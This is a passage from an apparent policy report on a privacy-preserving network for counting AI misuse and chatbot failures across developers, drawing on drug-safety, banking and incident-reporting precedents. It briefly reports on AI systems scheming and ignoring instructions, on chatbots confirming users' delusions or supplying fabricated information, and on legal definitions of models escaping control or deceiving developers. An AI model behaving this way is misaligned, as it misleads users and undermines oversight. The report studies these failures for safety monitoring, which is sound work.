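| One account, epsilon 1 each week | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| One account, epsilon 0.25 each week | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| One account, epsilon 1 for the whole year | 74 | 0.5 |
| One company that may add up to 10,000 accounts, epsilon 1 | 14,142 | Less than 0.01 |

A company might want the protection in the last row, which would hide whether D had 12 matching accounts or none, but the noise would also hide the excess. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that noise must grow in proportion to the limit on contributions, and that a limit set too low distorts the count. A had 52 matching accounts, so the limit would have to be at least that high. A limit of 60 would produce noise with a standard deviation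 of 85, more than twice the excess. With so few members, hiding one company's share means hiding a change about as large as the campaign. Companies therefore have to rely on secure aggregation and rules about queries to protect their shares, and use differential privacy to protect their customers.

Customers with several accounts get weaker protection. Someone with an account at each of the four developers could add four to the total, so their epsilon is 4 instead of 1. Similarly, the query can still detect a fraud ring because the noise is large enough to hide one account but too small to hide 36.

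Repeated queries also weaken the protection. Under simple addition, a weekly query at an epsilon of 1 adds up to an epsilon of 52 over a year. In the worst case, an account that matched every week could affect the odds by a factor of e<sup>52</sup>, a number with 23 digits. To keep the year's total at 1, the network would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 74 each week. More efficient accounting, which allows a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, could roughly halve the noise, but the excess would still be only about one standard deviation.

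An epsilon of 0.25 a week looks like a reasonable compromise for one count. For an account that matched in all 52 weeks of a year, this would add up to 13, but few accounts would match that often, and the total for one that matched in four weeks would be only 1. If the network counted many kinds of behaviour and let each account count towards up to five of them, it would need five times the noise in every count to give the same protection.

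If the centre added the noise, it would first see the exact total. Each developer could instead add the full amount of noise to its own count before masking it. At an epsilon of 1, the noise from the four developers would have a combined standard deviation of 2.8, and the excess would still be 3.8 standard deviations.

### Sealed hardware

Secure aggregation works well for adding but is awkward for more complicated tasks, such as recognising that two developers have the same customer. An alternative is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that encrypts the memory a program uses, so that the machine's owner should not be able to read the data or alter the program. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the program, which outsiders can compare with published code.

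Google has used this hardware to study Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how it works for users who have agreed to help improve the app:

1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits.
2. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, checks the program that wants the transcript and releases the key only if the program is on the list.
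3. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, puts the transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting.
4. The software counts the categories, adds noise and releases only the noisy counts.

Google's analysts can change the question they ask the language model without weakening the guarantee, because the last step limits what any answer can reveal. The key service also records how often each upload has contributed to a result. If Google restarted the service to erase that record, it would also destroy the keys.

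The amount of noise can leak information if it is set carelessly. Google's system estimates a suitable contribution limit from the data, using the 83rd percentile. Cheu and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to know whether Alice belongs to one category or two. The attacker mixes her record with 99 fake ones, 82 in one category and 17 in two. Alice's record then ranks 83rd, so it sets the limit and therefore the amount of noise. The attacker subtracts the known fake records from the result and uses the size of the remaining noise to estimate which kind of record Alice has. Google prevents this by making the estimate of the limit differentially private too.

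Lagzdin and Ramage give an epsilon of 1 for each user. But Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload separately, so a guarantee for a whole user depends on careful scheduling of their uploads. An AI network would have the same problem with a customer with thousands of conversations.

The Recorder project is good evidence that a company can categorise private text and publish noisy counts without its staff reading the text. But people still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which Cheu and colleagues assume is independent of Google. Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system doesn't prevent side-channel leaks, in which an observer learns something from a program's timing, its memory use or the length of encrypted files. Outsiders also can't verify that Google deletes uploads on time. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep discovering side-channel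 weaknesses, so Google's newer system combines sealed hardware with secure aggregation. If the hardware fails, only masked data should be exposed.

All four developers could send encrypted account records to one sealed machine. A program on it could remove duplicate customers, test each developer's count separately and release only a noisy total and a list of alarms. This would recover most of what secure aggregation loses. However, the records would leave the companies, which a query network is meant to avoid, and one flaw in the chip could expose all four developers' records.

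Scale is another limitation. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google's system processes up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch and runs only on ordinary processors. The bank query covers about 800,000 accounts a week, so reading one conversation from each would take at least eight batches. If the developers categorised the conversations themselves and sent only the labels, the sealed machine would have much less to do.

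### Letting outsiders ask the questions

OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software called PySyft that lets an outsider send a program to a data owner and receive only the approved result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with the video platform Dailymotion. Researchers wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it and ran it on real records of what its algorithm recommended. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Of OpenMined's trials, this is the most similar to a query on usage logs, but it involved only one company, which could refuse any question.

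The next trials tested AI models, with each side keeping something secret from the other. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used sealed hardware to run an evaluation with stand-ins for their real material: the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the calculation, approving it and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that went to transferring the files and computing the result. A weekly query would need approval in advance to avoid spending far more time on meetings than on counting.

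OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later trial with real secrets, in which two outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The trial shows that an AI developer will put a commercial model into such a system, but not whether several competitors would do the same with their customers' records.

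### What banks have learned

Banks have spent much longer than AI developers looking for criminals who operate across institutions. A money launderer may move funds through accounts at several banks, and each bank sees only the payments involving its own customers.

*Project Aurora* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, compared ways for banks to combine information to detect money laundering. It used artificial transactions with laundering schemes planted among them. In some arrangements, banks pooled records after encrypting names and account numbers and adding noise to the payments. In others, they used federated learning, in which each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model.

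| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms, compared with one bank's rules |
|---|---|---|
| One bank using fixed rules | Up to 25% | – |
| One bank using machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| A protected pool in each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| National pools that jointly train a model | About 70% | Over 75% |
| One protected international pool | About 75% | About 80% |
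| No pool, with banks jointly training a model | Slightly under 70% | About 40% |

BIS emphasises that collaboration could find up to three times as many launderers as a single bank's rules, but a large part of that gain came from replacing the rules with machine learning, which a bank can do alone. The arrangement without a pool, which is the most similar to a query network, found more launderers than one bank could. However, it was not clearly better than a single bank's machine learning at reducing false alarms, and it often missed the links between launderers.

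The privacy methods had mixed results. Without any protection, the best model found about 80% of launderers across borders, so protecting the international pool lowered the detection rate by only about five percentage points. The team had first planned to encrypt everything and calculate on the encrypted data, but the encrypted files were too large. BIS also warns that someone might reconstruct original records from the model updates that banks send during federated learning.

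Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a similar experiment with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions (Swift, 2025). A jointly trained model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. In a separate test, banks checked information about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. Swift planned to use real transactions in the next phase.

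These results probably overstate what AI developers could achieve. The designers of an artificial dataset choose how its criminals behave, and Aurora assumed that this behaviour stayed stable. A bank transfer also names the accounts at both ends, which links one bank's records to another's, whereas a request to developer A for a fake login page contains nothing that links it to a related request at developer B.

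Experience with real transactions is more limited. Five Dutch banks founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020 (Siegers, 2024, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*). ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* describes a pilot in which they combined a year of transactions for joint analysis. TMNL therefore showed that competing banks could pool real records, but this does not establish how many more criminals they caught by doing so.

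The banks decided to close TMNL in July 2024 after concluding that its model was incompatible with a new EU regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). Dutch plans to let banks jointly monitor every customer's transactions had already met opposition. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had called the measure massive and unprecedented, according to a government note on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate.

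BIS called for long trials on real data, run alongside banks' existing systems. In July 2025, it invited organisations to submit case studies for a second phase of Aurora that would include real-world tests. Five banks in Singapore have since begun pooling transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). That project could eventually provide the real-world evidence missing from the trials on artificial data.

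### When a participant sends the wrong number

If D reports 0 instead of 12 in the fourth week, the total falls to 100, and under secure aggregation nobody can tell that any count is wrong. D could also trigger a false alarm by adding 36 to its count. Hiding the counts does remove one reason to lie, because journalists could no longer single out D for a high number. Honest mistakes, such as a program that skips one data centre or uses last month's classifier, are probably a bigger danger than lies.

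Cryptography can catch some impossible answers. With a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing anything else, D could prove that its hidden count lies between 0 and 10,000. This would rule out a negative count or one with six extra zeros, but not a false count of 0. D could also run the query in sealed hardware that signs the result, which would prevent its staff from changing 12 to 0 afterwards, but they could still give the program an incomplete log. Beers and Toner mention checks for records deleted before an audit, but only as something future systems could include.

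An auditor with access to D's records could do more. The auditor would first check whether D sent the number it calculated. D would show the auditor its count of 12 and its three masks, and A, B and C would confirm the masks. The auditor could then repeat the sum and see whether it gives the 593 that the centre received. If D had added noise, it would have to keep a record of the noise too.

Checking that the log is complete is harder. D could give the auditor a hash of each day's log before it knew what the next query would be. If D later removed any records, the log would no longer match the hash. The auditor could also compare the number of requests in the log with the number D billed to customers, although free accounts would need another source, such as network traffic records. D would normally delete the text after 30 days, so the auditor would have to visit before then or arrange for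 D to preserve a sample.

Test accounts would let the auditor check D's count without relying on D's records. The auditor could write prompts that the shared classifier is known to flag, send them from 30 ordinary-looking accounts, and ask D afterwards whether its count included all 30. If D had left out a random 10% of its accounts, there would be a 96% chance that at least one test account was missing. The auditor would have to stop D from recognising the test accounts, and the centre would have to subtract them from the total.

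A developer may also have an acceptable reason to leave something out. In its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why. A query network could require developers to give the same notice.

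The bank query has a larger permitted gap because it excludes accounts whose text the developer doesn't store. If D moved many business customers to contracts under which it keeps no text, its count could fall without false reporting or a drop in misuse. Each developer should therefore report how many accounts it excluded, so the centre can tell when the excluded group is growing.

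## Counting failures that several AI systems have in common

Incident patterns resemble what drug-safety networks measure more closely than misuse campaigns do. The chatbot corresponds to the drug, the people who use it in a particular condition are the exposed population, and a dangerous reply or an injury is the harm.

Different companies' chatbots can fail in the same way because the companies train them in similar ways. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Claude that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A developer that trains a model on users' immediate approval may therefore encourage this behaviour by accident, and human feedback is still central to training.

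People in a mental health crisis make a useful test case, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures that seem to describe them.

### The published rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of three problems:

| Problem | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
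| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

Even OpenAI's two figures for suicide are defined differently: the share of messages includes hints, while the share of users doesn't. The rate also depends on whether it is measured by user, conversation or message. Suppose 10,000 people each have two conversations a week, with ten messages in each, and 15 of them each send five suicidal messages in one conversation. The rate is 0.15% of users, 0.075% of conversations or about 0.04% of messages.

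Anthropic's closest figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Its similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, while the Anthropic study counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. A man who believed that spies were following him would fit only OpenAI's category if Claude gently corrected him. A healthy student who received invented facts could still fit Anthropic's.

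The same study found signs of severe vulnerability, a category that includes acute crises of any kind, in about one conversation in 300. Over 95% of the classifier's answers were within one severity level of human ratings, but that figure includes any cases where the classifier confused "moderate" with "severe", which are one level apart.

In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition affects the count by applying two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. When they required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% qualified. When they accepted any mental health content, even if peripheral, the share was 4.90%, 23 times as high. About a third of the conversations their classifier flagged in a validation sample had been flagged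 by mistake.

Broader categories give even larger numbers. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites one analysis in which 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another in which users sought personal guidance in about 6% of Claude conversations. These categories differ, so the figures do not show that Claude's users are more troubled.

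OpenAI's figures also don't show how often ChatGPT responded badly. The company estimates that an update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, but it doesn't give the rate in real conversations before or after the update. In the companies' tests, a version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Claude Opus 4.5 met Anthropic's standard in 86% of longer scenarios. Each company wrote its own tests and standards, so the five-point difference means very little.

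### What a common query would have to specify

A network could ask every developer the same question. For suicidal users, the settings might be:

| Choice | Possible setting |
|---|---|
| Unit | Accounts, each counted at most once a week |
| Population | Adults using the consumer app, without business or test accounts |
| Condition | An explicit statement that the user currently intends or plans suicide |
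| Whose condition | The user's own, not that of a friend, patient or fictional character |
| Failure | A reply that encourages the plan or explains a method |
| Denominators | All active accounts, and accounts that meet the condition |
| Missing text | The number of accounts whose conversations the developer doesn't hold |

The setting for whose condition counts exists because existing software often ignores whose condition it is detecting. For example, the classifier Anthropic uses on Claude.ai to decide when to display details of crisis services also flags fiction about suicide. This is sensible for offering help, since an unnecessary banner does little harm, but a count of banners would include people who were writing fiction.

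The definition of failure should cover only obvious cases at first. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular responses were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, counts for a broad category such as "insufficiently supportive" would mostly reflect the judgment of whoever wrote the instructions.

The query needs two denominators because they can rank developers differently. Suppose A and B return these invented figures:

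| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Accounts with a suicidal user | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Of those, accounts that received a dangerous reply | 400 | 150 |
| Dangerous replies per million active accounts | 40 | 30 |
| Dangerous replies per 100 suicidal users | 2 | 5 |

B's chatbot fails suicidal users two and a half times as often as A's. A looks worse per active account only because a larger share of its users are suicidal. The last row is closer to what a drug regulator would want, because it counts harm among the people exposed to the risk.

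These numbers are large enough for each company to measure alone, so the main benefit of a network would be the shared definition. Comparing results could also help explain changes. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe risks became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Anthropic released new models that month, but the people giving feedback may also have changed. If other developers had found the same rise using the same measure, that would suggest a change in users or in a practice the companies shared. A rise at Anthropic alone would make its own models or feedback data a more likely cause.

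### How regulators search voluntary reports

Developers would still need to know which failures to ask about. Drug regulators identify many suspected harms from voluntary reports. They search these reports using disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular harm with the share for all other drugs.

A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Here is an invented collection of 2,000 reports about chatbots:

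| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 60 | b = 140 |
| All other chatbots | c = 90 | d = 1,710 |

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (60 ÷ 140) ÷ (90 ÷ 1,710) = 8.1

A ratio of 1 would mean that delusions were as prominent in X's reports as in the others. The 95% confidence interval is about 5.6 to 11.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

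Regulators can apply the method to reports because it doesn't require the number of users. It also tolerates some under-reporting. If people reported only 6% of every kind of problem, all four numbers would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay the same.

The ratio becomes unreliable when people report some problems more readily than others. If a news story about X prompted 60 more people to report old cases of delusion, the ratio would double to 16 without any change in the chatbot. If instead 560 people complained about an outage at X, the original ratio would fall to 1.6 and the warning would almost disappear.

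The ratio can also be high for a relatively safe product. If X had 100 million users and the other chatbots had 20 million between them, X would have 0.6 reports of delusions per million users and the others would have 4.5.

Reports on the antidepressant esketamine show how extreme these ratios can get. Omachonu and colleagues cite an analysis of 962 cases that found a ratio of 1,613 for dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. Esketamine does carry that risk, but its safety programme also specifically asks for reports of dissociation, which inflates the ratio. A prominent button for reporting delusions would inflate a chatbot's ratio for delusions in the same way. Some methods pull ratios based on only a few reports towards 1, but this doesn't correct for publicity.

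### What AI incident collections can support

The AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, are the nearest equivalents for AI. Both rely heavily on news stories. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) object that this favours novel, emotional or deadly incidents, and that a report can take weeks or months to enter a database.

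For disproportionality analysis, the bias towards news is probably the worse problem. Journalists rarely cover a chatbot's everyday errors, so the column for other problems would lack most of its cases. The same failure would also get more coverage if the company were famous. The ratio might then largely measure what reporters found interesting about each company.

Collections that people contribute to directly have similar limits. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation with almost 450 accounts of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. Most involved ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, while estimates for Claude ranged from 18 million to 30 million. We would therefore expect 30 to 50 times as many cases from ChatGPT even if the two were equally safe. A small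 number of Gemini cases would be more surprising, since Google claimed over 750 million users for it. Even that comparison is doubtful, because someone who asks Gemini a quick question has less exposure than someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours.

To avoid relying on the news, Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected conversations that people had posted on X. They looked for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its users or developers don't want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from over 183,420 transcripts. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so publicity is unlikely to explain the whole increase. However, people may also have been using AI agents much more by March, and only the developers have the records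 to check this.

Better reporting forms would help with part of this. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The EU's draft guidance on serious incidents is meant to be consistent with it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. If several collections recorded the system and the type of harm in the same way, an analyst could combine their reports and fill in the two-by-two table, though the reports would still cover only the occasions when something went wrong.

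### What the law requires developers to report

New laws will produce some reports that don't depend on journalists or volunteers. This was the position in December 2026:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority, such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
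| New York RAISE Act | Similar developers | Similar incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
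| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for the most widespread cases | National authorities or the AI Office | Largely waiting for the high-risk rules |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of referrals to crisis services | Yearly | Office of Suicide Prevention | Reports start in July 2027 |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve a death or injury, caused either by a stolen model or by one that has escaped its developer's control. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides,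 each in a separate conversation, the developer probably wouldn't have to report any of them.

Outsiders have not yet learned anything from these reports. Developers submit them through a confidential portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's first annual summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, and the August 2026 version of the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no summary as filed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the statute's text on the legal website Counsel Stack.

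Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, and the amendments that took effect in July don't seem to have changed that date. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says they postponed sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It is hard to see who would have to report under Article 73 before then, and a general chatbot may not count as high-risk even afterwards.

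Article 55 is more relevant to the mental health case because it covers the large models behind general chatbots, and the EU's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting these incidents. There appears to be no public collection of the reports.

SB 243 is the only law in the table that requires a count related to suicide, but the count will have no denominator. *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires operators to report the number of referrals and describe their procedures, and allows them to include nothing else. A company that offers help at the first hint of distress will report more referrals than one that misses most suicidal users. Once the state posts the figures online, the more careful company may look more dangerous. An earlier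 draft analysed by the California Legislature would have counted conversations in which the operator detected suicidal thoughts. That would have been somewhat better but would still have rewarded poor detection.

### Using a report to design a query

A report can suggest that a failure is occurring, and a query of developers' usage logs can then measure how often it occurs. Suppose three families tell a public database that chatbots advised a relative to stop taking medication for schizophrenia, and their reports name developers A and C. These could be the only cases in a year or a tiny fraction of the total.

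Database staff would first ask the families for transcripts. A link from the chatbot's sharing feature is better evidence than a screenshot, which someone could fake. The coordinating centre would then define the failure, perhaps as "the user mentions a prescribed antipsychotic and the reply recommends stopping it without consulting a doctor". The denominator would be all accounts that discussed stopping such a drug.

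A can also use the reported conversations to test its query. If A's program doesn't find the conversation the family sent, the definition is too narrow or the record is missing. A would have to preserve the conversation as soon as it received the report.

Each developer would return its two counts. If rates were high at A and C but near zero at B and D, investigators could look for something that A and C did differently from the other two. Similar rates at all four would suggest a common cause, such as training on the same kind of feedback. The developers could repeat the query after changing their models to check whether the changes had worked.

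Writing a good question takes practice. In Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, an Oxford group studied how people felt while using Claude, and Anthropic removed the results of one question because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading categories. The partnerships began in February 2026 and Anthropic published the first results in August. Waiting about six months would be too slow for a dangerous failure, but a network could prepare questions about suicide and psychosis in advance.

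The query would also find failures that nobody had reported, including bad advice that users were happy with. It couldn't replace reports entirely, since developers probably wouldn't think of every failure worth counting.

### What happened to the user afterwards

A usage log doesn't record what happens after the user stops typing, so the query can count dangerous replies but not the injuries they caused. Someone who describes a suicide plan and never returns, for example, may have recovered, died or switched to another chatbot.

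Sharma and colleagues looked for users who later told Claude that they had acted on a false belief or regretted following its advice. They found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions at odds with their own values in 0.018%. These figures are probably minimums, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have little reason to return and report it.

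Health insurers have a milder version of this problem, since their databases often miss deaths outside hospital and often lack the cause of death. The national death records that Fuller and colleagues planned to use list the wrong cause in 16% to 40% of cases, depending on the cause. AI developers could match users to death records only if they knew users' real identities, and doing so would link people's private conversations to their deaths.

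Other research starts with people instead of logs. Fortune (2026) describes a study led by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, which found patients whose delusions or mania seemed to get worse with heavy chatbot use. The study includes outcomes that logs lack, but people may also use chatbots more because they are becoming ill. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combines Reddit posts with a survey of how people who had used AI for support during distress responded afterwards. Such a survey can find people whom the conversation helped as well as those it harmed, but it can't include anyone who died.

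The most promising way to connect the two kinds of evidence is to ask users for permission. Mills Rodrigo reports that researchers have analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, relying partly on logs donated to the Human Line Project. Those donors came forward because something had gone wrong, so their experiences can't show how common such problems are. Developers could instead invite a random sample of users to share their conversations and answer questions a few months later. People in crisis might be less likely to agree or to reply, but researchers could at least compare the conversations of users who got better with those of users who got worse.

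## Who runs the network, who may ask and who may refuse

The law that led to Sentinel gave the FDA deadlines but no money, and it did not require insurers or hospitals to share data. For *The Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*, Abbott interviewed people who had built or advised on the system to find out why data holders joined anyway. Richard Platt, who led Sentinel's coordinating centre, told Abbott that the work was "15 percent technical and 85 percent governance". Whoever starts an AI network would probably also have to persuade developers to join voluntarily.

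### How the FDA won over data holders

The FDA chose to build Sentinel through contracts instead of regulations, so it needed terms that data holders would accept. They had good reasons to stay out. Exposing patients' records was a legal risk, and the data was commercially valuable and could embarrass them. For example, a hospital's records might show an unusually high rate of complications, or an insurer's might show that it often refused valid claims.

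Before choosing a structure, FDA staff held workshops and public meetings and paid contractors to study governance, privacy and database design. Marsha Raebel, who led Sentinel's work at the insurer and care provider Kaiser Permanente, said a central database would have been a nonstarter there. Six of Kaiser's seven regions joined the distributed version. Contractors also advised the FDA that a distributed network would be less attractive than a central one to lawyers looking for evidence of malpractice.

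The FDA paid partners roughly what participation cost them, and turned away some that wanted a lot of money without offering new data. None of Abbott's interviewees thought partners joined for the money. They mentioned a belief in drug safety and small professional rewards, such as co-authorship of papers. This account may be a little too favourable, because everyone Abbott interviewed had been involved in the programme and several data partners declined to talk.

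Harvard Pilgrim, a non-profit insurer in Massachusetts, won the contract to run the coordinating centre. The contract was worth $120 million for the five-year pilot and up to $150 million for the next five years. The FDA's programme manager put operating costs at about $10 million a year in 2014, so much of the rest of the money probably paid for development and research.

The FDA also limited Sentinel to safety questions. The agency's lawyers thought it could have gone further, for example by comparing how well treatments work, but that subject was politically divisive. The same records could have shown that one insurer's patients fared worse than a competitor's, which someone might have used in advertising.

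Partners could refuse a query, but Platt could not recall a partner with relevant data ever refusing. Their contracts required them to return results within a set time. The right to refuse therefore seems to have worked mainly as reassurance, and it gave the FDA a reason not to ask for anything its partners would reject.

Partners had much less influence over which questions the FDA asked. Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Sentinel System Principles and Policies* (2019), the FDA provides all the funding, sets all the priorities and makes the final decisions. Each partner has a seat on a planning board, alongside FDA and patient representatives, but the board only advises.

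### What cooperation cost

These choices limited what Sentinel could do. Abbott suggests a central database might have made Sentinel a better analytical tool, and the public might have benefited more if outsiders could have used it for other questions. One interviewee thought the FDA's exclusive access was the biggest threat to Sentinel's survival. England, by contrast, has a central store of about 10 billion health records, with names replaced by codes, which several kinds of organisation can use for different purposes. But England has a single national health service, and Abbott expects compulsory sharing in the United States would have led to lawsuits.

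Winning cooperation also took time. Congress passed the law in September 2007, the pilot began in 2009, and the full system opened in February 2016. The FDA team avoided asking Congress for dedicated money because it feared pressure for a "quick, splashy outcome". An AI network that started in December 2026 and took as long would open in 2035. It could move faster by starting with a few companies and one count, but before the first query it would still need a rule on who could ask questions.

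### Reporting on one's own product

Sentinel's partners are mostly insurers and health systems, while drug companies make the products under study. If a partner finds that a drug causes heart attacks, the finding mainly hurts the manufacturer and may even save an insurer money, since insurers pay for hospital stays. An AI developer that counts its own model's dangerous replies to suicidal users, by contrast, is collecting evidence against itself.

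The FDA's position would also be hard to reproduce, because an AI regulator would receive its data from the companies it could punish. The FDA regulates drug companies but has little power over the insurers that supply its data, so the insurers have little to fear from answering honestly.

For Sentinel's most detailed studies, investigators must disclose financial and other interests in the products concerned. A committee of a lawyer, a scientist and a member of the public, none of whom works on Sentinel's studies, judges whether those interests are a problem. In an AI network, every developer's investigators would work for the maker of one of the products, so disclosing that conflict would tell people nothing new.

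The conflict is weaker for some questions. Developers are the victims of unauthorised distillation, so they have good reason to report it fully. Fake bank login pages harm other people, but a developer can at least blame the fraudsters. The incentive to undercount is strongest for failures of the model itself. Drug-safety methods are best suited to counts of these same failures, which are where the network could least rely on developers' goodwill.

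Some other companies are closer to an insurer's position. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell several developers' models through their cloud services. A cloud company could run one query across all the models it sells, and its billing records might show that the same customer was using two of them. The query would miss people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. All three companies also build their own models, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. API aggregators may have less of a stake in any one model.

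Banks may be the best match, because they often bear the cost of fraud and don't make the chatbots. Each week, they could count the fake login pages aimed at their customers, and the coordinating centre could compare the trend with the developers' counts. If the banks saw twice as many pages while every developer reported a fall, the criminals might have moved to an open-weight model, or the developers' classifiers might have stopped working.

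### When a sponsor changes its aims

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), shows how much can depend on a network's sponsor. It covers about 12 million people through 11 private health care organisations. According to NBC DFW, the organisations sent the CDC anonymised records every year until 2001, but have since kept the data on their own servers.

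In 2002 Dan Burton, a congressman who believed that vaccines had injured his grandson, threatened to subpoena the patient records. Another congressman, Henry Waxman, warned that this could drive the health plans out of the programme. As a compromise, the CDC offered to let outside researchers apply for access. Mark Geier and his son David, who claimed that a preservative in vaccines contributed to autism, were among the first to do so. Dozens of studies, many of them based on Datalink records, have disproved a link between childhood vaccines and autism.

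The Geiers visited a CDC data centre in 2003 and 2004. Kaiser Permanente Northern California then complained that they had departed from their approved study, tried to merge files in a way that put patients' confidentiality at risk, and tried to remove files. Kaiser suspended their access to the Datalink. The Geiers denied the accusations.

In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had accused the CDC of hiding evidence in the Datalink's data, became health secretary, with authority over the CDC, which sponsors the Datalink. His department hired David Geier. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center page on the dispute, Kennedy wanted Geier to look for missing or altered information because Geier had worked with the data before. *Anti-vaccine quack hired by RFK Jr. has started work* reports that Kennedy told a Senate hearing in May that Geier's job was to examine the Datalink's data,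 not to do research.

That September, the department cancelled a meeting between Kennedy, Geier and the Datalink's managers a few hours beforehand. STAT's *HHS abruptly cancels CDC meeting with RFK Jr., anti-vaccine activist* (2025) reports that, according to an official invited to the meeting, its purpose was to discuss giving Geier more recent data. The same day, the CDC's former chief medical officer, Debra Houry, testified that a department official had pleaded with her for two days to give Geier access. It is unclear whether he received the newer data.

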